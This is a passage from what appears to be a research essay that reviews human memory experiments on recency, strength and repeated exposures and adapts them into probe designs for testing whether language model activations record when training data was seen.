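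In one 2003 experiment, half the words were common and half were rare, and they reappeared after 5 to 30 intervening words. Grove and Wilding report that the average judged lag was shorter for rare words at every actual lag. Concrete words also seemed more recent than abstract ones. In the 2005 experiments, items studied for 3,500 milliseconds seemed more recent than items studied for 1,500 milliseconds, and pictures seemed more recent than words. Lags in these studies ranged from 5 to 60 items.

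In these comparisons, the items that seemed more recent were of the kind that people recognise more accurately, as Hinrichs's theory predicts. This is hard to explain if people simply read off a stored date, since there is no reason a concrete word would have a later date than an abstract one. But only the study-time experiment varied the amount of exposure. The others compared different kinds of material, which may differ in more than strength.

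Margrove ran a similar experiment with famous and non-famous names and lags of 5 to 30. The recognition score was the proportion of repeated names people recognised, minus the proportion of new names they wrongly called repeated. It averaged 0.85 for famous names and 0.62 for non-famous ones. Famous names also seemed more recent, but the difference was statistically reliable only at lags 5, 10 and 20. This is puzzling because the recognition gap was widest at lags 25 and 30, where a strength account would seem to predict the largest difference in judged lag.

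Margrove's suggested explanation is that people judged the lag only of names they recognised. At long lags they had forgotten many of the non-famous names, and those they still recognised were the strongest. Suppose people recognise 97% of famous names and 85% of non-famous ones at a short lag, but 90% and 60% at a long lag. If strengths are normally distributed with equal spread, the gap in average strength between famous and non-famous names grows from 0.85 to 1.03 standard deviations across all names, but shrinks from 0.64 to 0.58 among recognised names. Selection therefore narrows the gap, as the explanation requires, but in this example it is far too weak to close it. A probe experiment can avoid the problem by testing every item, including those the model can no longer recall.

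Extra exposure doesn't always make an item seem more recent. In another of Margrove's experiments, 18 participants saw half of a set of non-famous names twice before the main list began, and typed the initials each time. They later mistook 18% of these names for repeats on their first appearance in the list, compared with 6% of the other names, so the earlier exposures had left some trace. But judged lags were no shorter for the names they had seen beforehand. Recognition scores were also nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.63, so the extra exposures may not have changed strength enough to affect the judgments. An experiment on a model also needs to check how much the extra exposures changed strength.

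A further experiment estimated the size of the effect. The day before the recency task, participants listed up to ten facts about each famous person. Judged lag increased by 0.44 items for each additional item of actual lag and decreased by 0.19 items for each additional fact listed. Going from one fact to ten thus shortened judged lag by 1.7 items, while going from lag 5 to lag 30 lengthened it by 11. The number of facts is only a rough measure of strength, so the true effect of strength may be larger. The regression also treated 2,136 judgments from 18 people as independent, which makes the effect look more certain than it is.

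### Whether judgments follow lag too closely

Hintzman argued in 2005 that strength cannot be the main basis for judgments of recency. In Margrove's summary of the evidence, lag affected recency judgments more than it affected recognition, and recognition confidence did not follow the same pattern as judged lag. If all these measures depended on a single strength, they should have changed together. Hintzman concluded that recency judgments also draw on a second factor, "factor T", which probably changes as a memory ages. He did not define it further.

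This conclusion is compatible with the earlier experiments. Suppose a person's judged lag is

judged lag = g(T) − b × S,

where T carries most of the information about time and b is small. Longer study then makes an item seem more recent, even though strength only biases a judgment that has another source. The fixed-lag experiments show that b is above zero, but not that T is absent.

Grove and Wilding's data illustrate the contrast Hintzman described. Between lag 5 and lag 25, recognition fell only from 88% to 83%, while the share of "25" answers rose from 7% to 48%. Percentages change slowly near their maximum, so standard deviations give a fairer comparison. Recognition fell by 0.22 standard deviations, while the quantity behind the recency judgments fell by 1.59 (from 0.83 to −0.76), about seven times as much.

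However, this ratio depends heavily on why people failed to recognise words. Suppose they missed 10% of repeats for reasons unrelated to strength, such as lapses of attention. Among the remaining repeats, recognition would have fallen from 98% to 92%, a drop of 0.59 standard deviations. If they missed 12% this way, recognition of the remaining repeats at lag 5 would have been perfect, and the drop in standard deviations would be impossible to estimate.

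Confidence ratings have a similar problem. In *Is Pupil Activity Associated With the Strength of Memory Signal for Words*, people rated their confidence on a five-point scale after lags of 1 to 32. Confidence fell with lag, but most ratings were at the extreme of the scale, which left little room for differences. If confidence ratings also contain more random noise than recency judgments, they will correlate less with lag even when both depend on the same strength.

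A better test is whether one underlying quantity can order all the conditions on both measures. If strength alone determines the averages of two measures, and each average always rises with strength, then the stronger of any two conditions must score higher on both. Differences in scale can change the size of the gaps between conditions but not their order, and noise of the same kind in every condition can't reverse the order of the true averages. When the researcher plots each condition as a point, with one measure on each axis, the points should fall on a single rising curve. Psychologists call this state-trace analysis. If condition A scores reliably higher than B on one measure and reliably lower on the other, no single quantity of this kind can explain both results.

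The test needs an experiment that varies strength as well as lag. When only lag varies, recognition and judged recency both decline as lag increases, and any two measures that do so fall on one curve when plotted against each other.

In Margrove's first experiment with names, the recognition score for famous names changed little with lag, while the score for non-famous names fell markedly. Famous names at lag 30 therefore appear to have been better remembered than non-famous names at lag 15, yet people judged them less recent. People judged recency only for names they recognised, but this selection doesn't explain the result. It narrows the gap in strength between famous and non-famous names, but cannot reverse it if the strengths in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

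A strength theory could still explain the reversal if people used different cut-offs for famous and non-famous names. One of Hinrichs's suggestions, comparing an item's present strength with its original strength, would have this effect. But it gives people more information than strength alone. If a fraction d of the original strength S₀ survives each intervening item, then

lag = log(S / S₀) / log d,

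and anyone who knows both strengths can work out the exact lag. Such a memory is path-dependent.

The reversal might also reflect two kinds of strength. Grove and Wilding recorded electrical activity from the scalp during their task and found two separate signals that were larger when people judged an item more recent. Earlier research had linked one signal to a general sense of familiarity and the other to recollecting details. A reversal therefore rules out explanations based on a single kind of strength, but not every explanation based on strength.

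### Conflict pairs for a probe

To run the same kind of experiment on a model, the researcher randomly assigns aliases to the cells of a grid, with training stage on one axis and the number of epochs on the other. Random assignment avoids the problem with pictures and rare words.

Every stage should contain the same mixture of doses. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a whole stage for 15 epochs, they also increased the time since every earlier stage. If each stage includes both high-dose and low-dose aliases, the stages can stay equally long.

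The researcher first trains an ordinary recency probe on aliases with equal numbers of exposures, and tests it on held-out aliases of the same kind. The researcher then tests the probe on conflict pairs, in which the older alias is more strongly memorised. The probe gets a pair right if it gives the newer alias the higher score for "late". Before this test, the researcher has to check that the finished model has memorised the older aliases more strongly, because if forgetting is steep, even a large number of exposures may not be enough to make this true.

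Suppose the probe orders 90% of equal-exposure pairs correctly but only 30% of conflict pairs. With 500 separate conflict pairs, chance variation has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so 30% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, and the probe is systematically choosing the older alias as the more recent one.

It would be easy to conclude that the probe detects only strength, but a simple calculation shows otherwise. Suppose recency and strength make separate contributions to the probe's score, which add together. Let *r* be the average advantage that recency gives the newer alias in a pair, and *m* the average advantage that strength gives the stronger one, both in standard deviations of the difference between two scores. In equal-exposure pairs, the newer alias is usually also the stronger one, so both contributions favour it. In conflict pairs they oppose each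 other. If the strength gap is equally large in both kinds of pair, the accuracies are

equal exposure: Φ(r + m) = 0.90, so r + m = 1.28

conflict: Φ(r − m) = 0.30, so r − m = −0.52,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving these equations gives r = 0.38 and m = 0.90. Strength contributes more than twice as much as recency, but recency still contributes something. On pairs of equal strength, the same probe should be right Φ(0.38), or 65%, of the time.

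The table gives the corresponding results for other accuracies on conflict pairs, still assuming 90% accuracy at equal exposure.

| Accuracy on conflict pairs | Contribution of recency (r) | Contribution of strength (m) | Expected accuracy at equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 0 | 90% |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 74% |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.90 | 65% |
| 10% | 0 | 1.28 | 50% |

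Accuracy above 50% means recency, or something else that varies with the training stage, outweighs strength for these pairs. Strength may still contribute, as it does in the 70% row. The size of the drop from accuracy on equal-exposure pairs also matters, and a drop from 90% to 70% would be clear evidence of a bias.

A score of 50% may mean that the two contributions cancel each other out. But the probe may also fail at these doses because its training data included none so large or small. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher can test the probe on pairs in which both aliases had the large dose, and on pairs in which both had the small one. If the probe orders these pairs well, it still works at those doses, and cancellation is the better explanation.

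Below 50%, the older alias's advantage outweighs the effect of recency. That advantage may come from stronger memorisation or just from more exposures, since the two vary together in conflict pairs.

These estimates depend on the size of the strength gap. If the gap were twice as large in the conflict pairs as in the equal-exposure pairs, the second equation would become r − 2m = −0.52. With the same 30% accuracy, r would then be 0.68, and the expected accuracy at equal strength would rise to 75%. A conflict-pair score is therefore hard to interpret without measuring strength for both kinds of pair.

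A low score also describes only this probe, and the activations might still contain a clear record of recency that the probe makes little use of because strength was easier to decode. The researcher can test for this by training a new probe on cells chosen so that strength no longer predicts the stage. If the new probe does well on held-out aliases from those cells, the activations contain information about the stage that strength does not explain.

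The complete grid also allows state-trace analysis, which compares the average probe score in each cell with the average log-odds of the trained answers. If the probe score depends only on strength and rises steadily with it, the cells should fall on one rising curve. They would not if, for example, stage 3 aliases with 20 epochs had higher log-odds than stage 6 aliases with five, but a lower score for "late". Averaging over the aliases in each cell removes most of the random measurement error, but the test still fails if the log-odds understate retention more in some cells than in others.

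### Holding recency fixed

The converse check varies strength while keeping recency equal, as Hintzman's study-time experiment did. Keeping recency equal takes some care when strength comes from repetition, because an item that appears more often is likely to have appeared more recently.

Caplan and Guitard (2026) faced this problem in *Spaced repetition and list-strength in recognition memory*, which examines whether strong words gain an additional recognition advantage when they share a list with weak ones. In the mixed lists of their first experiment, 16 strong words appeared four times, once in each quarter of the list, and 16 weak words appeared once. Every strong word was therefore last shown in the final quarter, but only four of the weak words appeared there.

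Some earlier studies put all the weak words in the final quarter, which makes the last presentations about equally recent but leaves no weak words earlier in the list. Caplan and Guitard instead spread the weak words evenly, then repeated their analysis using only the weak words from the final quarter of mixed lists. The pattern of results for spaced repetition did not change, so they ruled out recency as the explanation. The comparison is approximate because words within a quarter still differ somewhat in recency, and it discards three-quarters of the weak words in those lists.

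With a model, the researcher can equate recency in the training schedule without dropping any items. Suppose a stage lasts 20 epochs. Each strong alias appears in every epoch, and each weak alias appears in the final epoch and four earlier ones chosen at random. Shuffling the final epoch then gives both groups the same average date of last exposure. The average date of all exposures is epoch 10.5 for the strong aliases and epoch 12 for the weak ones. This difference makes the weak aliases slightly more recent, so it can't explain a tendency to label the strong ones as later.

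The recency probe then scores pairs of one strong and one weak alias from the same stage. A probe that detects only the date of last exposure should classify the strong alias as later in 50% of pairs. In the invented example, if the strength gap is as large as in the conflict pairs, the figure should be Φ(0.90), or about 82%. If the observed figure is far from 82%, the assumption that recency and strength add together is probably wrong, and so is the estimate of 0.38 for recency's contribution.

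## Giving each item two dates and varying them separately

An item with two exposures has two dates, one for each. If repetition only strengthens a single trace, the exposures merge into a sum that doesn't show how much each contributed. A person could then tell that the item was familiar but could not date the two exposures separately. If each exposure leaves its own record, both dates may be recoverable. A researcher can test which account is right by varying the two dates independently, asking about each one, and checking which date the answers follow.

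### Two positions in one list

Hintzman and Block used this design in 1971. They showed 44 people a list of 50 short nouns, one every five seconds, and told them only that a memory test would follow. Some words appeared twice. Afterwards, people judged which tenth of the list each word had appeared in, and gave two answers if they thought they had seen it twice. The table shows the average positions given for repeated words that received two answers.

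| Actual first position | Actual second position | Judged first position (tenth of list) | Judged second position (tenth of list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–8 | 15–20 | 2.18 | 7.16 |
| 3–8 | 43–48 | 2.36 | 8.04 |
| 9–14 | 15–20 | 3.55 | 7.49 |
| 9–14 | 43–48 | 3.14 | 8.14 |

Moving the first appearance later raised the first answer by about 1.1 and the second by only 0.2. Moving the second appearance later raised the second answer by about 0.8 and left the first almost unchanged. An F value compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and is around 1 when there is no effect. F was 24.4 for the effect of the word's first position on the first answer, and 10.67 for the effect of its second position on the second answer. The effect of each position on the other answer had an F below 1.

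The evidence for two records is that each answer moved with its own date and hardly at all with the other. The distance between the two answers is not evidence, because when people wrongly gave two answers for a word that had appeared only once, in positions 3 to 8, those answers were also far apart, at 2.86 and 6.85.

However, the record was crude. When the second appearance moved by 28 positions, or 5.6 tenths of the list, people's answers moved by less than one tenth. People also gave two answers for only 50% to 61% of the repeated words, so the result applies only to words they remembered as repeated.

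In another experiment, Hintzman and Block showed 33 people two lists about five minutes apart. A word could appear zero, two or five times in each list, and people later judged how often it had appeared in each. Frequency in the first list explained 89.6% of the variance among the average judgments for that list, and frequency in the second list explained 7.2%. For judgments about the second list, frequency in that list explained 86.4% and frequency in the first list explained 10.2%. All four effects were statistically reliable, so people distinguished the lists well but not perfectly.

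A strength theory could explain this result by assuming that each word has one trace per list. Hintzman and Block replied that allowing two traces instead of one is a bigger step than allowing many instead of two. Their position experiment had also separated repetitions within a single list.

The separation is weaker when the lists follow each other closely. In *On the independence of judged frequencies for items presented in successive lists*, Reichardt, Shaughnessy and Zimmerman (1973) presented words up to ten times per list, with only a frequency test between the lists. For the second list, the correlation between actual and judged frequency was 0.88 when the words were new, but 0.57 when they were reused from the first list at different frequencies. Yet people later recalled the first list's frequencies about equally accurately in both cases (0.76 with reused words and 0.81 with new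 ones).

Earlier exposures therefore affected judgments of later ones, but not the reverse. One possible reason is that people had judged the first list before they heard the second, and may have partly remembered their answers. Reichardt and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a different response scale for the final test.

### When repetition makes an item seem older

Position in a finished list is not quite the same as recency, because people can place a word relative to the beginning and end of the list, but they judge recency relative to the moment of the test.

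In 1967, Peterson had people judge how many items had passed since a word's latest appearance. An extra appearance four items before the latest one made no consistent difference to their judgments. In 1969, Peterson, Johnson and Coatney varied the spacing between repetitions. Repeated words seemed more recent if the repetitions came back to back, but not if other items came between them. The researchers concluded that immediate repetition strengthens one memory trace and spaced repetition creates several.

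Hintzman tested a wider range of spacings in an experiment published in 2010. The analysis covered 23 students who went through a list of 620 words, most of which appeared three times. The gaps between the first and second appearances and between the second and third were each 5, 10 or 30 words, in every combination. Each time the students recognised a word, they judged how far back it had last appeared.

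When a word appeared for the third time, judgments of its recency mainly followed the distance to the second appearance, as they should. But the gap between the first two appearances also affected them. When that gap was 30 words, the word always seemed older than a word seen only once before at the same distance. When the gap was short, the word usually seemed more recent. These effects cancelled out in the overall average, so repetition appeared to have no effect.

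Strength can explain why a short gap makes a word seem more recent, but it can't explain the reversal. Let s(t) be the strength left by an exposure *t* items ago. After two exposures, the total is

s(t_last) + s(t_first),

which is never less than s(t_last) alone. A longer gap should reduce the advantage of the repeated word towards zero without making the word seem older. The students also recognised 98% of words on their third appearance even when the first gap was 30, compared with 91% to 94% on the second appearance. The repeated words were therefore better remembered, yet seemed less recent.

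The reversal doesn't follow from storing two separate traces either. People might sometimes have retrieved the older trace by mistake, but that would require them to have lost the newer one after as few as five words. They would also have to have lost it more often when the *earlier* gap was long, which is hard to justify.

### Asking for the first date or the last

In Hintzman's next three experiments, some people judged how long ago a word had first appeared, and others judged how long ago it had last appeared. The design varied the two distances separately.

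Hintzman plotted the results in what he called influence graphs. For each question, one bar shows how strongly people's answers correlated with the true first date, and another shows the same for the true last date. He calculated the correlation for each person from their average answers in four conditions, then averaged across people. Squaring the correlation estimates the share of variance in the answers that the date explains.

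The fourth experiment, which used colour photographs, produced the clearest graph. It includes only trials on which people correctly reported two earlier appearances. Answers about the first appearance correlated at 0.77 with the first date and 0.44 with the last. Answers about the last appearance correlated at 0.07 with the first date and 0.97 with the last. Answers thus correlated more strongly with the date being asked about, a pattern known as a crossover.

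These correlations depend partly on how far the experimenter moved each date. In the photograph experiment, the first appearance moved from 18 to 35 items back, but the last only from 5 to 11. It is fairer to compare the ratio of the two effects between the two questions, because changing a date's range scales that ratio by about the same factor for both. The table gives the effects in items of judged distance, calculated from Hintzman's condition averages. The third experiment used words and slightly different distances.

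| Experiment and reported appearances | Question | Effect of moving the first date | Effect of moving the last date | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, one reported | First | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Words, one reported | Last | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Words, two reported | First | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Words, two reported | Last | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Photographs, two reported | First | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
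| Photographs, two reported | Last | 0.4 | 5.3 | 0.07 |

When people remembered only one appearance of a word, their answers mainly followed the last date, even if they were asked about the first. When they remembered two, their answers depended heavily on which date they were asked to judge. For words, answers about the first appearance followed both dates about equally, so there was no crossover, but the influence of the first date relative to the last was still roughly four times as high as in answers about the last appearance.

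Different people answered the two questions, so the two groups might have studied the items differently. Hintzman considered this unlikely because everyone had to respond to every item as it appeared. The groups also performed similarly at recognition and at judging frequency.

### Later exposures as reminders of earlier ones

Hintzman proposed that a repeated item reminds people of its earlier appearance, and that they remember being reminded. On his account, this memory includes roughly how much time passed between the two appearances.

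The idea came from an unexpected result in Hintzman and Block's *Memory for the Spacing of Repetitions* (1973). They asked 56 people how many words had come between two events in a list. Judged spacing rose steadily with actual spacing when the events were two appearances of the same word (F = 36.0), but barely changed when they were single appearances of two different words (F = 1.1). If people judged spacing by subtracting one stored date from another, they should have done about equally well in both cases.

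Hintzman, Summers and Block (1975), in *Spacing Judgments as an Index of Study-Phase Retrieval*, tested the explanation with related words such as "queen" and "king", where the second word should remind people of the first even though nothing is repeated. Judged spacing rose with actual spacing for related pairs, at least as steeply as for repeated words, but again showed no reliable change for unrelated pairs. Jacoby and Wahlheim (2013), in *On the importance of looking back*, similarly found that people judged more accurately which of two events was more recent if the later one had reminded them of the earlier one.

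In the 2010 article, Hintzman expressed the account as a weighted sum:

judged distance = α × (distance to the last exposure) + β × (remembered gap between exposures).

People should ignore the gap when judging the last date (β = 0) and add the two distances with equal weight when judging the first (β = α). For the photographs, β was about 7% of α when people judged the last date and 64% when they judged the first, so they shifted the weights in the right direction, but not far enough for the first date.

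The same formula can explain why repetition sometimes made words seem older, if people judge every distance against what is typical in the experiment and can't fully ignore the gap. A gap of 30 then counts as long and makes the word seem older, while a gap of five makes it seem more recent. With β at 15% of α, the model explained 98.6% of the variance among the condition averages. Most of that variance came from the distance to the last exposure, which any reasonable model would capture, so the close fit is weaker evidence for this formula than the figure suggests.

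| Finding | One accumulating trace | Separate traces | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can judge two dates partly independently | No | Yes | Yes |
| Close repetition makes an item seem more recent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people compare gaps with a typical one |
| Widely spaced repetition makes an item seem older | No | No | Yes, with the same assumption |
| People can judge the gap between repetitions but not between unrelated words | No | No | Yes |

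The reminder account fits these results best, but it is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether the first trace stays unchanged, gains new information or is replaced by a new one.

A more recent finding is hard for all three accounts to explain. In *An illusion of time caused by repeated experience*, Sherman and Yousif asked people when things had *first* happened. People placed repeated experiences further back in time, with a distortion of up to 25% of perceived time. A strength account predicts the opposite, since repeated experiences are better remembered. According to the review *Distortions of space and time in and around objects and events*, the bias also appears over a full week, and existing memory models do not readily explain it.

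People might be inferring from more repetitions that the first exposure was earlier, although they gave varied answers when asked about this. The inference would be sound, because if *n* exposures fall at random over a period, the first comes on average 1/(n + 1) of the way through, which is a third of the way for two exposures and a sixth for five. A probe could learn the same shortcut, so an experiment on a model should give every item the same number of exposures.

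### One probe for each date

In the version for a language model, every alias appears in two of six training stages, with five epochs in each. The researcher randomly assigns each alias a first stage of 1, 2 or 3 and a last stage of 4, 5 or 6, with equal numbers in all nine combinations. Every alias then has the same total exposure, every stage has the same length, and the two dates are independent. Using every possible pair of the six stages would work less well, because the two dates would correlate at 0.5.

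The researcher then trains two linear probes on the finished model's activations, one to predict the first stage and one to predict the last. On held-out aliases, the researcher measures how much each probe's output changes with each date, as in an influence graph.

Suppose activations reflect only strength, and 70% of strength survives each later stage. Under the toy rule, the nine groups have these strengths at the end of the run:

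| | Last stage 4 | Last stage 5 | Last stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage 1** | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| **First stage 2** | 3.7 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| **First stage 3** | 4.2 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

Moving the first date from stage 1 to stage 3 adds about 0.9 to an alias's strength. Moving the last date from stage 4 to stage 6 adds 2.55. If a probe's output is

y = a + b × strength,

the effects on the output are 0.9b and 2.55b, and their ratio is 0.34 whatever the values of *a* and *b*. The two probes can differ only in *a* and *b*, so both must have this ratio. Training a probe to predict the first date cannot make it more sensitive to that date relative to the other.

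Such a probe would still beat chance at predicting the first date on held-out aliases, because its output would correlate with that date at 0.32 across the nine groups. But its output would correlate with the last date at 0.94. Decoding the first date above chance is therefore not evidence that the activations record it separately, and the researcher has to report the probe's sensitivity to both dates.

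Ratios become unstable when an effect is close to zero. An equivalent test avoids the division. For any single scalar that the probes read linearly,

(effect of first date on first probe) × (effect of last date on last probe)
= (effect of last date on first probe) × (effect of first date on last probe).

If the two products differ reliably over several training runs, the probes must be reading at least two dimensions. This test applies to any single scalar, including ones other than memorisation strength. For example, if the probes' only source of information were the accuracy signal in *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, the two products would also have to be equal.

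With this test, the researcher never has to measure strength, which is a major advantage over adjusting for strength or matching it. A single strength must give both probes the same ratio, even if no available measure captures it.

### Curves and several strengths

The equation assumes that activations vary with strength along a straight line. If they vary along a curve, the two probes could pick out different parts of it and give somewhat different ratios. A crossover is stronger evidence because most kinds of curvature would not explain it.

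To see why, consider only the four corner groups of the grid. For any probe, the average effect of the last date minus the average effect of the first is

y(stages 1 and 6) − y(stages 3 and 4).

If both dates raise both outputs, a crossover therefore requires the first-date probe to give the higher output to aliases from stages 3 and 4, and the last-date probe to give the higher output to aliases from stages 1 and 6. If strength is the only source of both outputs and both rise steadily with it, both probes must give the higher output to the stronger group. In the example, that is the group from stages 1 and 6, with a strength of 5.8 against 4.2.

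A single scalar could produce a crossover only if the output rose and fell repeatedly as strength increased. In the example, the output would have to rise as strength goes from 3.3 to 4.2, drop sharply between 4.2 and 4.3, and then repeat the pattern twice. That could work only if aliases within a group had almost identical strengths. The activations that Krasheninnikov and colleagues recorded overlap far too much between stages for this to be likely.

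A crossover rules out the explanation that the probe reads a single memorisation strength, but the probe could still be combining two strengths that fade at different rates. Suppose the slow-fading strength keeps 90% of its value per stage, the fast-fading one keeps 50%, and each stage of training on an alias adds one unit to both. Moving the first date from stage 1 to stage 3 raises the slow strength by 0.14 and the fast one by 0.09. Moving the last date from stage 4 to stage 6 raises the slow strength by 0.19 and the fast one by 0.75. A probe that subtracts a quarter of the fast strength from the slow one would barely respond to the last date but would still respond to the first.

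In 1971, Hintzman and Block considered a related idea, in which short-term strength represents recency and long-term strength represents frequency. They rejected it because a word would then have only one apparent recency. But if both strengths contain contributions from both exposures, suitable combinations of them can recover each date. Such activations would contain information about timing, although no part of them would be a stored date. The two-date experiment can show that this information exists, but it can't show what form the information takes.

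Something like a reminder could also occur in training. When a model trains on an alias again, the size of the update depends on how much the model has retained from the first exposure, because a higher loss usually produces a larger gradient. The second exposure could therefore affect the model differently after a long gap than after a short one, even if the first left no other trace.

The comparison from 1973 suggests a way to look for this. The researcher trains a probe to estimate the gap between the two exposures of one alias. As a baseline, the researcher estimates dates for pairs of aliases that each appeared in only one stage and subtracts one date from the other. If the errors in the two dates are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the error in their difference has standard deviation √2 × σ. If the probe's error for repeated aliases is much smaller than that, it is probably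 using something that the second exposure preserved about the first.

A probe may also fail to find the first date because early stages are hard to tell apart, as they were in the training-order study even without repetition. To check for this, the researcher should include some aliases trained only in an early stage and confirm that a probe can date them. If it can't, its failure on repeated aliases does not show that the second exposure erased the first date. Longer stages may make the early dates easier to distinguish.

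### Why re-exposing a whole dataset is not enough

The seventh training stage in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' study resembles this design because the model trained a second time on one of the six datasets. The result ruled out the date of first exposure as the main thing the axis reflects, but another direction could still encode that date.

The experiment can't settle this, because all the repeated aliases within each run had the same first date and the same last date. Across runs, the first date varied from stage 1 to stage 6, but the last date was always stage 7, so we can't measure a probe's sensitivity to the last date. The gap between the two exposures also changed in step with the first date. The repeated aliases had twice as many exposures as the others, so a probe that separated the two groups might be detecting the amount of training.

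The mixed training comes closer to what is needed, because every alias had the same total exposure and the same final period of training, yet some effect of its original stage survived. That effect could be a separate record of the early date, or a small difference in strength that the mixed training never removed. Distinguishing these possibilities requires varying the last date too. If the probe detects only leftover strength, moving the last exposure should change the probe's output in the same proportion as it changes the output of a probe trained to read the last date.

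## Checking whether mistakes follow strength or exposure count

When a person or a probe wrongly picks the more often repeated of two items as the more recent, the cause could be either that item's strength or its exposure count. Psychologists faced this problem in experiments where one item of a pair had appeared twice and the other once.

### Repetition and wrong answers

Morton (1968), in *Repeated items and decay in memory*, gave people a string of digits and then asked which of two digits had occurred more recently. They did worse when the older digit had appeared twice, as a strength account predicts, but the effect was small. Proctor and Lewis (1974), in *Effects of association and repetition in memory for temporal order*, report that Morton's participants were right only 51.7% of the time without a repetition, and about five percentage points less often with one.

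Proctor and Lewis found a larger effect with words. Sixteen students listened to lists of 16 words and repeated each word aloud. The two test words came at positions 8 and 10, and on some trials the older one had also appeared at position 2, 4 or 6. This extra appearance didn't change when either word was last heard, but accuracy fell from 62% without it to 49% with it. On the scale used earlier for conflict pairs, the newer word's advantage fell from 0.30 standard deviations to −0.04, so one extra exposure cancelled the benefit of coming two positions later.

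Most of the students also mentioned the repetitions unprompted, and all confirmed noticing them when asked. This is a problem for Morton's model, in which people know only a word's strength and so should be unable to tell one appearance from two. If the students did know the counts, they may have used them to answer.

A second experiment gives some evidence that exposure count is not the whole explanation. The older test word appeared only once, but on some trials a related word earlier in the list readily brought it to mind. Accuracy fell from 65% to 48% when the related word was at position 6 and to 51% when it was at position 4, about the same drop as repetition had caused. Accuracy changed little when the related word was at position 2, and it did not drop when the association ran mainly from the test word to the related word. A reminder can strengthen a memory without adding an exposure,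 so this result favours strength. However, participants might have wrongly remembered seeing the test word twice, and the experiment had only 16 participants.

### Asking which item is older

In 1974, Flexser and Bower added a question to separate the accounts more sharply. People went through a long list of words with test pairs mixed in, and many pairs contained a repeated word and one that had appeared once. Half the participants said which word was more recent, and the other half said which had occurred earlier in the list.

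A person who judges recency by strength should call the stronger word newer and the weaker word older. Repeating a word should therefore make people choose it more often when asked which word is newer and less often when asked which is older. Instead, repetition made them choose the word more often in both cases.

Flexser and Bower explained this with a multiple-trace account in which the dates on the traces are somewhat inaccurate. A repeated word then has two chances to produce a date that seems later than the other word's, and two to produce one that seems earlier. They also asked people how often each word had appeared. The preference for the repeated word was strongest when people gave the correct counts, which Flexser and Bower took as a sign that these people had retrieved both traces.

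Hintzman pointed out in 2010 that guessing could produce the same results. Suppose a person remembers that A appeared twice and B once, but has no idea when. The three appearances, A₁, A₂ and B, could have come in six orders:

- A₁A₂B and A₂A₁B
- A₁BA₂ and A₂BA₁
- BA₁A₂ and BA₂A₁.

A comes first in four of the six and last in four of the six, so it is the best guess whichever question the experimenter asks. This strategy requires people to know the counts, which also explains why the preference was strongest when they reported the counts correctly.

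In 1976, Galbraith published evidence that fits guessing better than comparing separate dates. In some of the test pairs, A appeared twice and then B appeared once, so B was the more recent. If people compare inaccurate dates, they should wrongly choose A more often when its two appearances are close together, because the first one is then nearer in time to B. Galbraith's participants made the error more often when the appearances were further apart. Hintzman's explanation is that people are more likely to remember a word as repeated if other items separated its appearances. Strength could also explain Galbraith's result, since spaced repetition usually improves memory more than immediate repetition does, so the evidence against strength comes from the reversed question.

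| Finding | Strength | Separate, inaccurate dates | Guessing from counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrongly call a repeated older item more recent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People also choose repeated items as older | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spacing the repetitions makes the first error more common | Yes, if spacing strengthens memory | No | Yes, if people notice spaced repetitions more often |
| A related word can have the same effect as a repetition | Yes | No | Only if people miscount |

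Each account needs an extra assumption to explain every row. People may well use more than one kind of information, and guess from counts when they remember little about the dates.

The experiments by Sherman and Yousif raise the same question about guessing. In one, 50 people saw pairs of pictures that had first appeared one after the other, and said which they had seen first. One picture in each pair had later reappeared between one and four times. People chose that picture 78% of the time, although it had always come second. More repetitions made the error more common. In another experiment, the number of repetitions people had noticed predicted the size of the bias, and adding the actual schedule of repetitions did not improve the prediction. Guessing from counts would produce this pattern, because people can use only the repetitions they remember.

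To test this explanation, Sherman and Yousif surveyed participants after a version of the task in which they placed pictures on a timeline. On average, participants said they had used their knowledge of repetitions on 39% of trials. If they did so equally often in the paired task and chose at random otherwise, they would have picked the repeated picture about 70% of the time, not far below the observed 78%. But people who reported using the strategy more did not show a larger bias (r = 0.05), which the researchers cautiously took as evidence against guessing. With 50 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.32, so a moderate relationship remains possible. People may also be poor at reporting how they made their judgments.

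### How well a probe could do by counting

Hintzman's argument applies to any number of exposures. Suppose one item has *n* exposures and another has *m*, all at independent random times. Each of the *n* + *m* exposures is equally likely to be the last, and *n* of them belong to the first item. The probability that the first item has the later last exposure is therefore

n / (n + m).

The same reasoning gives the same probability that the more frequent item has the *earlier* first exposure. A probe that detects only exposure counts, and always labels the more frequent item "later", would score 67% on pairs with two exposures against one and 83% on pairs with five against one. It would score about as well on unseen items, without using any record of time.

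The two-against-one score changes slightly if dates come in stages. If every exposure is assigned at random to one of six training stages, and the researcher drops pairs whose last exposures fall in the same stage, the score is 69%.

Counts cannot explain the main results of the training-order study, because every alias had 20 exposures. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model might also help recover the order of its pretraining data. Counts would matter much more there, because some names appear in ordinary text thousands of times more often than others. If a name with 100 mentions and a name with one mention are both scattered at random, the common name is mentioned last in 99% of cases. A probe could therefore look almost perfect while detecting only how common a name is. Merullo and colleagues' estimates suggest that representations contain information about frequency.

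A researcher can detect a probe that relies only on exposure counts by splitting the test pairs into two groups. The later item is the more frequent one in the first group and the less frequent one in the second. Such a probe will get every pair right in the first group and every pair wrong in the second. If it reads the counts noisily, it might score 90% and 10% instead. Either way, the two accuracies average 50%, so weighting the groups equally removes the advantage of guessing from counts.

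Giving every item the same number of exposures is better still, because it also removes the cue from the probe's training data. But the model may still memorise some items more strongly than others.

### Reversing the question

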